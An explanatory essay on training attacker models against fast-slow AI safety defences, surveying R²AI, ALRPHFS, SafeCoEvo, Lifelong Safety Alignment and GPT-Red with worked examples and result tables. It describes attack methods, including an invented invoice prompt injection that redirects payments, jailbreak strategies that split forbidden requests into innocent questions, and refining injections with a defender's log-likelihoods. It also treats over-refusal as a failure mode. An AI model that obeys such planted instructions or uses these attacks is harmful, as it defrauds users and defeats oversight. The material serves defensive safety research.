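# Adversarial co-evolution of an attacker model and a fast–slow safety system during continual learning

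## What does it mean for a safety system to evolve with an attacker?

Adversarial co-evolution is a way of training AI systems for safety in which an attacker and a defender learn against each other. The attacker is a model that learns to produce inputs or situations that make the defender behave unsafely. The defender learns to behave safely under attack while still doing the legitimate work people ask of it. Whenever one side improves, the other has to adapt. The name comes from biology, where hosts and parasites shape each other's evolution.

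The method responds to the problem that safety training can go out of date. A developer usually gives a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) some safety training before releasing it. This training typically relies on a fixed collection of hostile prompts. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), these prompts come from existing attack techniques or from human red teamers, people whose job is to make the model misbehave. After the release, people invent attacks that aren't in the collection. The developer also keeps changing the model, to add skills or connect it to new tools, and any such change can disrupt its safe behaviour.

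Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, criticised one-off testing on similar grounds, including that a static test can cover only a limited range of scenarios. They wanted developers to use today's surprises to prepare for larger ones. Co-evolution is one way to try this, since the attacker is meant to keep producing new surprises.

### Attacks, and the training that answers them

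A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. A user who wants dangerous instructions might ask for them as part of a scene in a novel. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as though the user had given it.

The usual measure of both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce an unsafe result. Lower is better for the defender. A verifier decides which results are unsafe, and it may be a written rule, a classifier or another language model (many papers call it the judge). *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) gives a typical pair of figures for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. For attack methods that had been kept out of the defence's training, the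 ASR fell from 12.54% to 2.31% after the defence was allowed to learn from them. The lower figure is useful as a measure of how well the system catches up once someone has found an attack, but it doesn't show how the system would do against the next one.

Most attackers and many defenders in this field are trained with reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, each one gets a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. An attacker might earn a point whenever the verifier marks the defender's answer as unsafe, and the defender might earn one for an answer that is both safe and useful. *Learning to Attack and Defend* trains both sides this way, with several rewards that each score a different aspect of a response.

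Adversarial training, the older idea underneath, means training a model on attacks against itself. With an image classifier, the trainer alters a few pixels of a picture of a stop sign until the classifier misreads it, then trains the classifier to give the right answer for the altered picture. In their survey, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the goal as

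$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters θ, x is an input, y is the right answer to it, δ is the attacker's alteration, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is. The inner part searches for the alteration that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the model to keep that damage small on average over the data. The method requires specifying in advance Δ, the set of alterations open to the attacker. For pixels, one can cap the size of the change. I doubt anyone could specify such a set for language, where an attack may be any text at all.

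Co-evolution replaces the single optimisation with a pair of updates. If $A_t$ stands for the attacks in play at round t and $D_t$ for the defences, Dong and colleagues' description comes to this:

$$A_{t+1} = U_A(A_t; D_t), \qquad D_{t+1} = U_D(D_t; A_t)$$

Each side's update rule takes the other side's current state as an input. The same attack can therefore work well in one round and be useless in the next because the defence has changed.

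One model can act as both attacker and defender. In self-play, a model practises against itself, as a chess program does when it plays both colours. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies this to safety, with a single language model that writes attacks and learns to resist them in one reinforcement-learning loop. The paper acknowledges a limit, which seems inherent to this setup, that the variety of the attacks depends on the harmful goals they start from and on how inventive the underlying model is.

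This happens over time, so it is a case of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new material instead of starting afresh. A spam filter updated every week on the latest spam does this. The constant danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. For example, a translation model trained further on legal contracts may get worse at everyday speech. Defences have the same problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues) starts from the observation that the obvious remedy for a new attack, training the model further on it, weakens robustness to earlier attacks if done naively.

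### The R²AI proposal

In September 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory combined these ingredients in a proposal called R²AI, for "Resistant and Resilient AI". They presented a later version, *Position: Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that AI systems' capability is growing much faster than their safety, whereas the two should rise together under what they call the AI-45° Law.

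Sun and colleagues sort existing safety work into two paradigms. "Make AI Safe" adds alignment training and guardrails to a finished model, which they think leaves it brittle and reactive. "Make Safe AI" tries to build safety into the model from the start, but struggles with risks that its designers did not foresee. Their own formulation, "safe-by-coevolution", is a form of "Make Safe AI" meant to fix that weakness by having the system keep learning safety. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and a co-author, has taken the criticism of guardrails into Chinese policy debate. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports his argument, in the official magazine of China's internet regulator, that companies build models first and add safety later.

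In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues compare existing safety practice with their proposal, R²AI. They list high defence costs and failure under irreversible risks for existing practice, and low costs and resilience "across all risk levels" for R²AI. They give no measurements for the comparison, so R²AI's listed advantages are best read as aims. The two approaches also overlap, because one of R²AI's main parts is a filter on inputs and outputs, which is ordinarily called a guardrail. R²AI differs from existing practice mostly in the loop that keeps changing the filter and the model behind it.

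The two Rs in R²AI are resistance and resilience. Sun and colleagues define resistance as withstanding threats and making attacks require more resources, and resilience as recovering from attacks, growing stronger under them and adapting to new risks. Resistance is mainly for known threats, and resilience for unforeseen ones. A bank with a thick vault door has resistance. If it also notices a break-in, limits the loss and changes its procedures before the next attempt, it has resilience too.

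The design has four components:

- The fast defence (the authors' "Fast Safe Model") is a cheap, quickly updated filter, made of rules and specialised detectors, that screens what comes in and what goes out.
- The slow defence ("Slow Safe Model") is a large reasoning model that produces the actual answers and acquires durable safe behaviour over longer periods. It also takes the cases that are too ambiguous for the filter.
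- The safety wind tunnel is a simulated test environment, after the tunnels in which engineers test aircraft. It holds the attacker, which its operators can aim at either defence or at both, and the verifier.
- The external environment is the world in which people use the system. Nobody builds this one. The developers' part is to monitor it, log what goes wrong and collect users' reports.

### One threat, once around the loop

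Suppose a company uses an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares the payments. The case and all its numbers are invented.

In the test environment, the attacker generates invoices that contain a prompt injection, an instruction telling the assistant to send the money to a different account. The fast defence has no rule that covers this, so it lets an invoice in. The slow defence processes the invoice and prepares a payment to the new account. The fast defence then checks the outgoing payment order and passes it because it looks ordinary.

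The verifier checks that the assistant changes a payee only when an employee has asked for it. The payment breaks this rule, so the verifier records a failure, and the system stores the attack, the response and the verdict as one record for later training. Of 100 such invoices, 30 succeed, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%.

The failure is now used to update both defences, at different speeds. Within hours, the fast defence has a new detector for payment instructions in the text of invoices, and the attack success rate (ASR) on the same 100 invoices drops to 4%. The detector is narrow, so the same trick in a delivery note would probably get past it. Retraining the slow defence takes longer and is meant to work more generally. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for paying genuine invoices correctly and for ignoring instructions inside any document. The training data has to include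 genuine invoices because suppliers do sometimes change banks. An assistant that stops work every time a supplier says so is over-refusing, which means it refuses legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones.

The attacker's old invoices now earn it almost no reward. Training pushes it towards whatever still works, perhaps a message that resembles routine correspondence about an order, and the ASR climbs back to 20%. The defender has improved since the start of the round, but the ASR has risen because the attacker has changed. Conversely, an attacker that has stopped finding new attacks will make a mediocre defender look excellent. An ASR measured during co-evolution therefore means little unless we know which attacker produced it.

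Meanwhile, a real customer reports a fraud committed with a doctored delivery schedule, a method that had not appeared in the simulation. The attacker trains on the report, and the next round starts with the updated attacker.

Researchers have built parts of this loop. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026) describes CEMMA, a system that runs an evolving attacker against the current defender and adds each successful jailbreak to an archive. It then pairs every archived attack with a safe response and fine-tunes the defender on these pairs together with benign data. The attacker then starts again on the retrained defender. This cycle covers the attacker, the verifier and the retraining of the slow defence in the invoice example, but not the quick patch or the customer's report.

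### The immune system as a model

Sun and colleagues take their inspiration from biological immunity, and the comparison fits in several places. The fast defence reacts at once to threats it recognises, while the slow defence stores a record of past failures and uses it against later ones. The wind tunnel works somewhat like a vaccine, exposing the system to a harmless form of a threat so that it is better prepared for the real one. Over-refusal resembles autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack its own tissue.

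Dong and colleagues describe artificial immune systems, an earlier family of methods that turn immune memory and the distinction between self and non-self into algorithms, with applications such as detecting intruders on a computer network. Making that distinction is the hard part for a language model, because a supplier's honest notice of a new bank account can have the same wording as a fraudulent one.

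R²AI acknowledges that its analogy with evolution fails when harm is irreversible. A population can survive the death of one organism because others live and reproduce, but a catastrophic failure of an AI system may leave no surviving population to learn from it. The paper therefore adds a mechanism that halts the system after a serious failure and rebuilds it from earlier versions that its operators trust. This may well restore the model, but it cannot bring back a payment that has left the bank, still less undo the larger disasters the paper considers. To prevent such harms, the loop would have to find the weakness in simulation first.

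### The claim

R²AI is a position paper that describes and argues for a design but reports no experiments. The 2025 version nevertheless states that co-evolution "guarantees that safety development scales alongside model capability". The conference abstract is more modest and speaks of a scalable path to continual safety, but in the slides Sun and colleagues still propose to "use induction to guarantee continual safety". They reason that a system will remain safe if it starts out safe and every update keeps it safe.

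The claimed guarantee needs testing. In the invoice example, the defences improved because the attacker happened to try invoices and the verifier happened to have a rule about payees. If either had been missing, the attack success rate would have fallen by the end of the round, but the system would still have had the same vulnerability.

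## Why have a fast defence and a slow one?

In the invoice example, the company had a new detector within hours but had to wait much longer for a retrained assistant. R²AI has both kinds of defence, though one would be simpler, because attackers can easily get around a filter on its own by rewording the message, and retraining a large model after every incident is expensive. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SafeCoEvo* that frequent retraining may also interfere with the abilities people use the model for.

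Sun and colleagues base the two defences on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description of human thinking as a quick, instinctive "System 1" and a deliberate "System 2". A defence can be fast because it judges a case quickly or because its developers can change it quickly. R²AI's fast defence should be fast in both ways, but a filter that judges a message in milliseconds could still go unchanged for a year.

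### The path of a request

As in the invoice example, the fast defence checks both the incoming request and the outgoing answer. When it passes a request on, it attaches notes for the slow defence about anything suspicious. Sun and colleagues expect the fast defence to do most of the routine safety work.

Developers can adjust the fast defence by hand while it runs. Sun and colleagues don't require it to remember attacks for long or generalise from them. They leave both tasks to the slow defence, which they would build from a leading general-purpose model.

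### Escalating doubtful cases

The simplest way to combine a fast judge with a slow one is a cascade. A fast filter checks every input and passes it, blocks it or escalates it to a slower model, which then decides whether to pass or block it.

Suppose that 1,000 harmful inputs arrive (the numbers are invented). The filter wrongly passes 20 of them, blocks 680 and escalates 300. The slow model misses 5% of the escalated inputs, which makes 15. In total, 35 harmful inputs get through. If p is the share that the filter passes outright, e the share it escalates and s the share of escalated inputs that the slow model misses, the total share of misses is

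$$m = p + e\,s = 0.02 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.035$$

The table shows what happens when one part of the system improves.

| Change | Passed outright (p) | Escalated (e) | Missed by slow model (s) | Total misses (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 30% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Slow model misses half as many | 2% | 30% | 2.5% | 2.75% |
| Slow model misses nothing | 2% | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| Filter escalates half of what it used to pass | 1% | 31% | 5% | 2.55% |

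Even a perfect slow model leaves the total at 2%, because it never receives the 20 inputs that the filter passed. Only a more accurate or stricter filter can lower the total, and a stricter filter also escalates more harmless inputs, which adds delay and expense.

The formula holds only for a given mix of attacks. An attacker who finds one kind of input the filter always passes can send only that kind, and then almost every attack succeeds. The 5% also has to come from tests on escalated inputs, which are probably harder than average because the filter couldn't classify them confidently.

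In R²AI's own routing, by contrast, the slow defence writes every answer, so the 20 inputs that slipped past the filter reach it too. If it responds unsafely to 5% of them as well, the total falls to 0.05 × (0.02 + 0.30) = 1.6%, and the final check on the output may catch some of those unsafe responses. A better slow defence would then reduce all the misses. However, 5% may be too optimistic for inputs that arrive without a warning. If the slow defence failed on half of those, the total would be 2.5%. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the slow defence should examine unflagged requests as carefully as flagged ones.

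Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a cascade to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small classifier reads every exchange between user and model and sends about 10% of them to a larger one. Neither classifier writes the answer. Because a flag from the small classifier only leads the larger one to check the exchange, the developers could set the small one to flag the vast majority of the attacks they knew from their own testing. This keeps p low, at least for known attacks.

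The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. Running the small one on all traffic and the large one on a tenth of it therefore takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large one on everything. With newer models and better engineering, the two-stage system used less than a fifth of the compute of the single classifier Anthropic had tested before. Human testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, almost the same rate as the two in 226,000 for the single classifier, though on average they needed less time to find one. A later version's first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reads the answering model's internal activity and needs almost no compute. This version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

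Cascades can save a lot of money without making attacks much easier. But Anthropic tested this cascade with human attackers, and the classifiers didn't keep learning from an attacker model during the tests.

### ALRPHFS: learned patterns and slower reasoning

*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) comes closer to R²AI's design. It protects agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. The system has a library of risk patterns, short general descriptions of how an agent comes to do harm. One pattern might describe an agent that follows a third party's instructions and gives someone access without permission.

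Xiang and colleagues extract the first patterns from R-Judge, a collection of 569 recorded agent interactions with safety labels, and remove near-duplicates. They then improve the library in rounds, before anyone uses it:

1. The language model GPT-4o, acting as the attacker, writes variations on harmful cases. From the second round on, it also starts from the attacks that succeeded in the round before.
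2. The current defence tries to catch them.
3. For each attack that gets through, the system works out why and adds or revises a pattern.
4. It tests the new library on old and new attacks, and goes back to the previous version if the change has made things worse.

The system also practises on harmless cases that look dangerous. In one, an agent received a malicious instruction by email and reported it to the user. The defence wrongly flagged the report. The revised pattern covers only agents that carry out such an instruction.

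When the agent is in use, the system turns each request or action into a short description and scores its match with the library by keyword overlap and similarity in meaning. If the score is high enough, the fast stage blocks the action. Everything else goes to slow reasoning, in which a language model blocks what is clearly harmful and allows what is clearly safe. In unclear cases, it lets low-risk actions proceed under monitoring and investigates high-risk ones before deciding.

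The fast stage never approves anything on its own, so p in the formula is zero and all the misses come from the slow stage. This also leaves the slow stage with a lot of work. On tests with deliberate attacks, the system used about 4,900 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task, while simply asking the same model to judge the risk used about 2,100. Xiang and colleagues list this heavy token use among their system's limitations.

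They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. The first two columns of results come from TrustAgent, a benchmark in which agents can do harm by mistake, without an attacker. The last column comes from Agent Security Bench, which contains deliberate attacks.

| Version of ALRPHFS | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Accuracy on deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
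| Complete | 21.79% | 21.74% | 79.38% |
| Without slow reasoning | 52.12% | 11.32% | 39.38% |
| Without adversarial rounds | 34.62% | 34.78% | 63.75% |

Slow reasoning catches many more harmful cases but nearly doubles the false alarms. The adversarial rounds improve both, which is good evidence that practice against an attacker can make a pattern library more precise as well as more complete. On TrustAgent, the complete system still misses about a fifth of the harmful cases and flags about a fifth of the harmless ones.

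In ALRPHFS, "fast" and "slow" refer only to how long the system takes to judge. The slow reasoner doesn't learn. Only the library changes, and it stops changing before the tests begin.

### Two speeds of learning

Giving a system two speeds of learning is a response to the stability–plasticity trade-off. The more easily a learner changes, the faster it picks up new things and the faster it loses old ones.

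A very simple learner shows this. Suppose a filter keeps a suspicion score w, between 0 and 1, for a certain phrase. After each message that contains the phrase, it updates the score:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,w_t + \eta\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the message was a fraud and 0 if it was honest, and η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.5, three frauds in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.875, but ten honest messages then bring it below 0.001. With η = 0.05, the three frauds raise it only to 0.14, but it is still 0.085 after the ten honest messages. A filter with the higher η would react to a new fraud almost at once but forget it by the time it came back, while one with the lower η would learn rather little but retain most of it.

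Neuroscientists explain human memory in a similar way. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, and the neocortex slowly learns general patterns from them, with the help of repeated replay.

In R²AI, both defences learn from the same verifier. When the verifier detects a violation, the system splits the signal into a short-term part for the fast defence and a long-term part for the slow one. In the invoice case, the short-term part led to the new detector, and the long-term part led to retraining the assistant.

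Sun and colleagues say that this split ensures "effective credit assignment", meaning that each component learns from its own share of the success or failure. They don't give a rule for dividing it, and the right rule isn't obvious. The fraudulent invoice got past the filter on the way in, the assistant, and the filter on the way out. The verdict "unsafe" doesn't show which of them should have stopped it. If training penalises the filter in full, the filter may start blocking every invoice with new bank details, including those the assistant could have handled. One could rerun the case with one component switched off or replaced to see what changes, but this takes extra computation for every failure.

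If the filter stops every invoice attack, none reaches the slow defence, which may therefore not learn to resist them. R²AI partly remedies this by letting its operators aim the attacker directly at the slow defence.

### The game between the two defences

Sun and colleagues describe the two defences as players in a cooperative Stackelberg game. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first, knowing that the other (the follower) will see the move and choose the best reply. This game is cooperative because both defences work for safety.

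The slow defence leads and the fast defence follows. The slow defence is trained on the assumption that the fast defence will always respond with the best filter for the moment and that the environment will keep changing. The fast defence is trained to find the best filter against current threats, with the slow defence and the environment treated as fixed.

Sun and colleagues give the game only in words. One way to write it down is

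$$f^*(s) = \arg\max_f J_F(f;\, s, E_{\text{now}}), \qquad s^* = \arg\max_s \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[J_S(s, f^*(s);\, E)\big]$$

where f is the filter, s is now the behaviour of the slow defence, $E_{\text{now}}$ is the current environment, and E ranges over the environments that may come. $J_F$ and $J_S$ are the objectives, the numbers that each side's training tries to make as large as possible.

At the company with the invoices, the filter can deal with the fraud now in circulation, so the slow defence would gain little from training the assistant on exactly the same invoices. It's better to train it on what the filter will probably miss, such as the same trick in a delivery note.

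The paper doesn't specify the filter's objective, $J_F$, or the slow defence's, $J_S$. If the two were identical and covered the same environments, it wouldn't matter which defence led, because whichever led would choose its part of the best combination. The order matters because the filter's objective concerns today's threats and the slow defence's concerns future ones. The weight given to usefulness also matters, because a filter rewarded only for stopping attacks will learn to block too much, however well the assistant behaves.

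Finding the best slow defence is also difficult in practice, because it requires working out the best filter for each candidate, which takes a lot of computation when each candidate is a large model. The filter is also designed as if the slow defence were fixed, which is reasonable between retrainings but fails when a new version arrives. For example, if the new assistant asks an employee to confirm every change of account, an old rule that blocks all such changes only causes over-refusal.

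Sun and colleagues claim that this structure "resolves the traditional speed–accuracy trade-off", but no one can check this without the objectives. The trade-off remains in the systems with measured results. ALRPHFS, for instance, achieves its accuracy by using slow reasoning on most cases.

### Turning slow lessons into fast safeguards

Sun and colleagues also expect lessons to move from the slow defence to the fast one. Responses that at first need careful reasoning should become quick reactions over time, much as a driver stops having to think about changing gear. This would reduce the computation needed for safety.

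The usual technique is distillation, in which a small or quick model learns to reproduce the judgements of a larger or slower one. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) applied a related method to a guard, a model that judges whether a prompt or response is safe. The guard was trained in stages to reason in internal numerical states instead of writing its reasoning out. Across eight benchmarks, it matched a guard that writes out its reasoning on macro-F1, a score that counts both missed dangers and false alarms, and ran 12.9 times as fast.

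Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, built a guard by distilling a teacher model that considers both a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt. The guard was 19.4 times as fast as its teacher when handling one prompt at a time, and did better in most tests. It can also reconstruct the reasoning in words on request, which would help a developer check what a fast defence has learned.

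Islam and colleagues showed that the transfer can work at least once, with a frozen teacher. R²AI's slow defence keeps changing, so its developers would have to keep repeating the transfer without losing what the filter had learned from earlier versions of that defence.

Filters also may not need to be taught to reason. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) points out that moderation is a short labelling task with few possible answers, and suggests that written reasoning may help little in such tasks. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that reasons from a written safety policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform this model, which can also be slow and expensive to run. Where such examples exist, ordinary training may be enough for the fast defence. But a new kind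 of attack comes with very few examples, and a reasoning model could supply the missing labels.

Scarce examples are a problem for quick patches in general. *LiSA* (2026) argues that retraining a guard is poorly suited to deployment, where failures are rare and the only feedback may be an occasional, possibly false, user report. It instead leaves the guard unchanged and organises the reports into reusable guidance.

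### SafeCoEvo: quick rules and a slower guard

Cheng and colleagues built a system that learns at two speeds and tested it on a stream of 1,024 episodes, each with a task for an agent to do. The agent's model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, stayed the same throughout, while two things around it changed.

The fast defence is a safety harness, written material that steers the agent. It contains general safety instructions, a memory of confirmed lessons, procedures for recurring situations, limits on risky actions, and rules for using the guard's verdicts. After each episode, the system may revise any of these based on what happened. It leaves out details such as task names so the lessons apply to other tasks.

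The slow part is the guard, a separate model that judges individual actions. Cheng and colleagues trained it once, after episode 512, with reinforcement learning on the judgements collected so far. Missing a dangerous action costs it more than raising a false alarm. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training minimizes this quantity. The first term rewards good verdicts and limits the size of each update. The second measures how far the guard's verdicts have drifted from those of the original guard. β sets the balance between them, so a larger β gives more stability and less plasticity.

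The table gives the results over the whole stream. SHE, an earlier system that also revises its safety rules from experience, was the strongest competitor.

| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without added defences | 74.71% | 22.66% |
| SafeCoEvo, nothing changes | 28.42% | 43.75% |
| SHE | 24.06% | 63.93% |
| SafeCoEvo, only the harness changes | 17.97% | 75.20% |
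| SafeCoEvo, harness changes and guard trained | 14.01% | 76.08% |

Cheng and colleagues state that SafeCoEvo reduces unsafe outcomes "by 10.05%" and improves task success by 12.15% compared with SHE. These figures are percentage points, so writing them as percentages understates the relative gains. Unsafe outcomes fell by about 42% and task success rose by about 19% relative to SHE.

Unsafe outcomes fell by 14.41 points compared with the version in which nothing changes. The harness accounts for 10.45 of those points and the guard for 3.96. The guard could help during only half the stream, and in that half its training reduced unsafe outcomes by 7.81 points.

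Cheng and colleagues then froze the system and tested it on 300 new episodes. The rate of unsafe outcomes was 7.67% both with and without the guard's training. A second round of training, on the full stream, lowered the rate to 5.67%. In this experiment, the quickly revised rules accounted for most of the generalisation to new cases, although generalising is the slow part's purpose in R²AI.

The new episodes came from two benchmarks. On 200 episodes with deliberate attacks, the version that had learned had no unsafe outcomes and completed 88% of the tasks, while the unchanging version had 20% unsafe outcomes and completed only 2%. On 100 episodes about general safety, however, the unchanging version did better, with 17% unsafe outcomes against 23%. The difference is small, but there is no sign that learning from the stream helped with these cases.

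SafeCoEvo tests only part of R²AI's design. Its harness and guard both sit outside the model that does the work, so what R²AI calls the slow defence was never trained. *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does train the working model. It first improves the safety instructions and procedures, changing one component at a time and keeping a change only if it raises the average reward without harming safety or usefulness. It then trains the model to follow the improved instructions and procedures, first on examples of good behaviour and then with reinforcement learning.

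With Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, from 2.37% to 0.79%, a threefold reduction from an already low level. The absolute change was much larger on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, where the refusal rate rose from 28.98% to 83.83%. Here, lessons pass from the written rules into the model, as complementary learning systems would suggest. This is the reverse of the transfer that Sun and colleagues hope will reduce the resources that safety requires.

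The "co-evolution" in the titles of both papers refers to parts of the defence that change together. In SafeCoEvo, the threats come from two existing benchmarks in a fixed order, regardless of what the defence learns. SafeEvolve likewise draws its tasks from a given distribution. ALRPHFS has an attacker that responds to the defence, but it is GPT-4o with new instructions each round, and its weights never change.

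## How does the attacker learn to make harder threats?

Reinforcement learning can change the attacker's own weights, which stay fixed in ALRPHFS. The attacker proposes a threat, the defender responds, and the verifier's score determines how training changes the attacker. In symbols, training looks for

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_\phi,\; y \sim D(a)}\big[\,v(a)\; s(a,y)\,\big]$$

Here φ is the attacker's adjustable parameters, a is an attack, y is the current defender D's response, and s is the verifier's score. The factor v is 1 if the attack follows the rules of the exercise and 0 if it breaks them.

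A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same goal. Suppose the attacker writes eight fraudulent invoices and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so training makes the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. After the company retrains its assistant, only one of the next eight invoices succeeds, and it gets a weight of 0.875. Each success gets more weight as successes become rarer, so nobody has to define a "harder" threat. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and this method learns nothing from the batch, so a good attacker also needs some way to learn from failed attempts.

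### Sources of feedback

The easiest feedback to get comes from the defender's responses. The invoice assistant's reply may show that it recognised the planted instruction, or that it took the instruction seriously but lacked permission to change the account. Either reply helps the attacker, even though the attack failed. The system usually needs another language model to score these replies, and that model can make mistakes.

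The task environment can show more plainly whether an attack worked. A short program can check whether the payment went to the new account, but this check works for only one goal. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that a prompt injection can aim at any behaviour the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. No single grader covers all these goals, so an attacker that trains on many of them needs many checks.

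Real incidents show what people outside the laboratory are trying. Developers can train the attacker on reported attacks, such as the one the customer reported in the invoice example, and Sun and colleagues also want them to base all simulated attacks on deployment data. This could stop the attacker from drifting into tricks that work only in the simulation, if the incident reports are reliable.

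### Lifelong Safety Alignment

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system in which an attacker and a defender take turns learning. The attacker, called the Meta-Attacker, is an open 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The defender starts as RR, a model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks.

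To give the attacker a start, GPT-4o extracts strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaking. The attacker applies these strategies to forbidden requests, and a verifier made of two language models sorts the attempts into a buffer of successes and a buffer of failures. The attacker then trains while the defender stays frozen:

1. The attacker reads the failed attempts at a request, works out why they failed, and writes a revised or new strategy with a prompt that uses it. On the first pass, it writes eight of these for each request.
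2. The defender responds to the prompts, and the verifier judges the responses.
3. The system stores the successes in the success buffer. It adds each failure to the record of earlier failures at the same request, so the attacker has a longer history to read next time.
4. The cycle repeats up to five times, or until the attacker has succeeded at 95% of the requests. Halfway through and at the end, the system fine-tunes the attacker on the success buffer.

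In this design, a failed attempt changes only what the attacker reads, while a successful one also changes its weights.

Next, the defender trains while the attacker stays frozen. Another model writes refusals to the successful attacks, and the defender trains on these refusals, ordinary conversations, and harmless requests that look harmful. Starting each new defender from the original RR model is meant to reduce forgetting.

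Wang and colleagues ran two rounds. They tested each pairing on 100 requests held out of training, with eight attempts per request, and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked.

| Stage | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55% |
| Round 1, after the attacker trains | 73% |
| Round 1, after the defender trains | 4% |
| Round 2, after the attacker trains | 9% |
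| Round 2, after the defender trains | 7% |

These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, a rate of 73% corresponds to about 15% per attempt, and 7% to about 0.9%. These conversions are rough because attempts at the same request are probably not independent.

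In the second round, the attacker gained five requests out of 100 and the defender won back two, changes too small to establish much. LAT, another hardened model, gives a clearer measure of the attacker's progress because it was not used in the training and so stayed equally difficult throughout. The attack success rate against LAT rose from 39% to 57% in the first round, but only to 60% in the second. The attacker had clearly learned something that also works against a model it was not trained against.

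The kinds of attack also changed. In the first round, fictional scenarios and role-play were the most common successful strategy, at about a quarter of the total. Against the retrained defender, their share fell below 5%, and abstract technical language and hypothetical questions replaced them as the most common strategies. The attacker also found a way to split a forbidden request into a series of innocent-looking questions. This resembles a published type of attack that the ten papers didn't cover.

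The choice of attacker model mattered. After the first round of training, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model reached 8% against RR, while a reasoning model of the same size reached 52%. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one, at 78% compared with 73%.

The defender's average score on general abilities hardly changed over the two rounds, moving from 56.20% to 56.32%. But its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 75.44% to 68.46%, and its instruction-following score fell from 60.07% to 54.08%. An improvement on one coding test offset much of these losses in the average.

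### How GPT-Red trains

Wang and colleagues' attacker faced one frozen opponent at a time. OpenAI has since trained attackers on a much larger scale. In December 2025, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described automated red teaming with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker that specialises in prompt injections.

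GPT-Red makes indirect injections, like the one in the invoice example, and direct ones, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as those from the company that runs the assistant.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a self-play loop in which the attacker and a group of defenders train at the same time. Each pass has seven steps:

1. The system picks a training environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
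2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the output of a tool, and a goal such as leaking a password or deleting files. It also gives the attacker some background, for example the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tries out ideas on the defender and submits one final attack. The system discards the trial runs.
4. The system checks that the attack and the environment are legitimate. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
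5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The system computes the rewards, checking whether the attack succeeded and whether the defender completed its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

Because the defender's reward also depends on its original task, it can't do well simply by refusing to work.

**Query access.** The trial runs in step 3 help the attacker learn from failure. GPT-Red writes a draft and sends it to the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, verdicts from judge models, and often the log-likelihoods, which show the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. If two drafts both fail, but the second raises the probability of the harmful action from one in a million to one in a hundred, the attacker can discard the first and improve the second.

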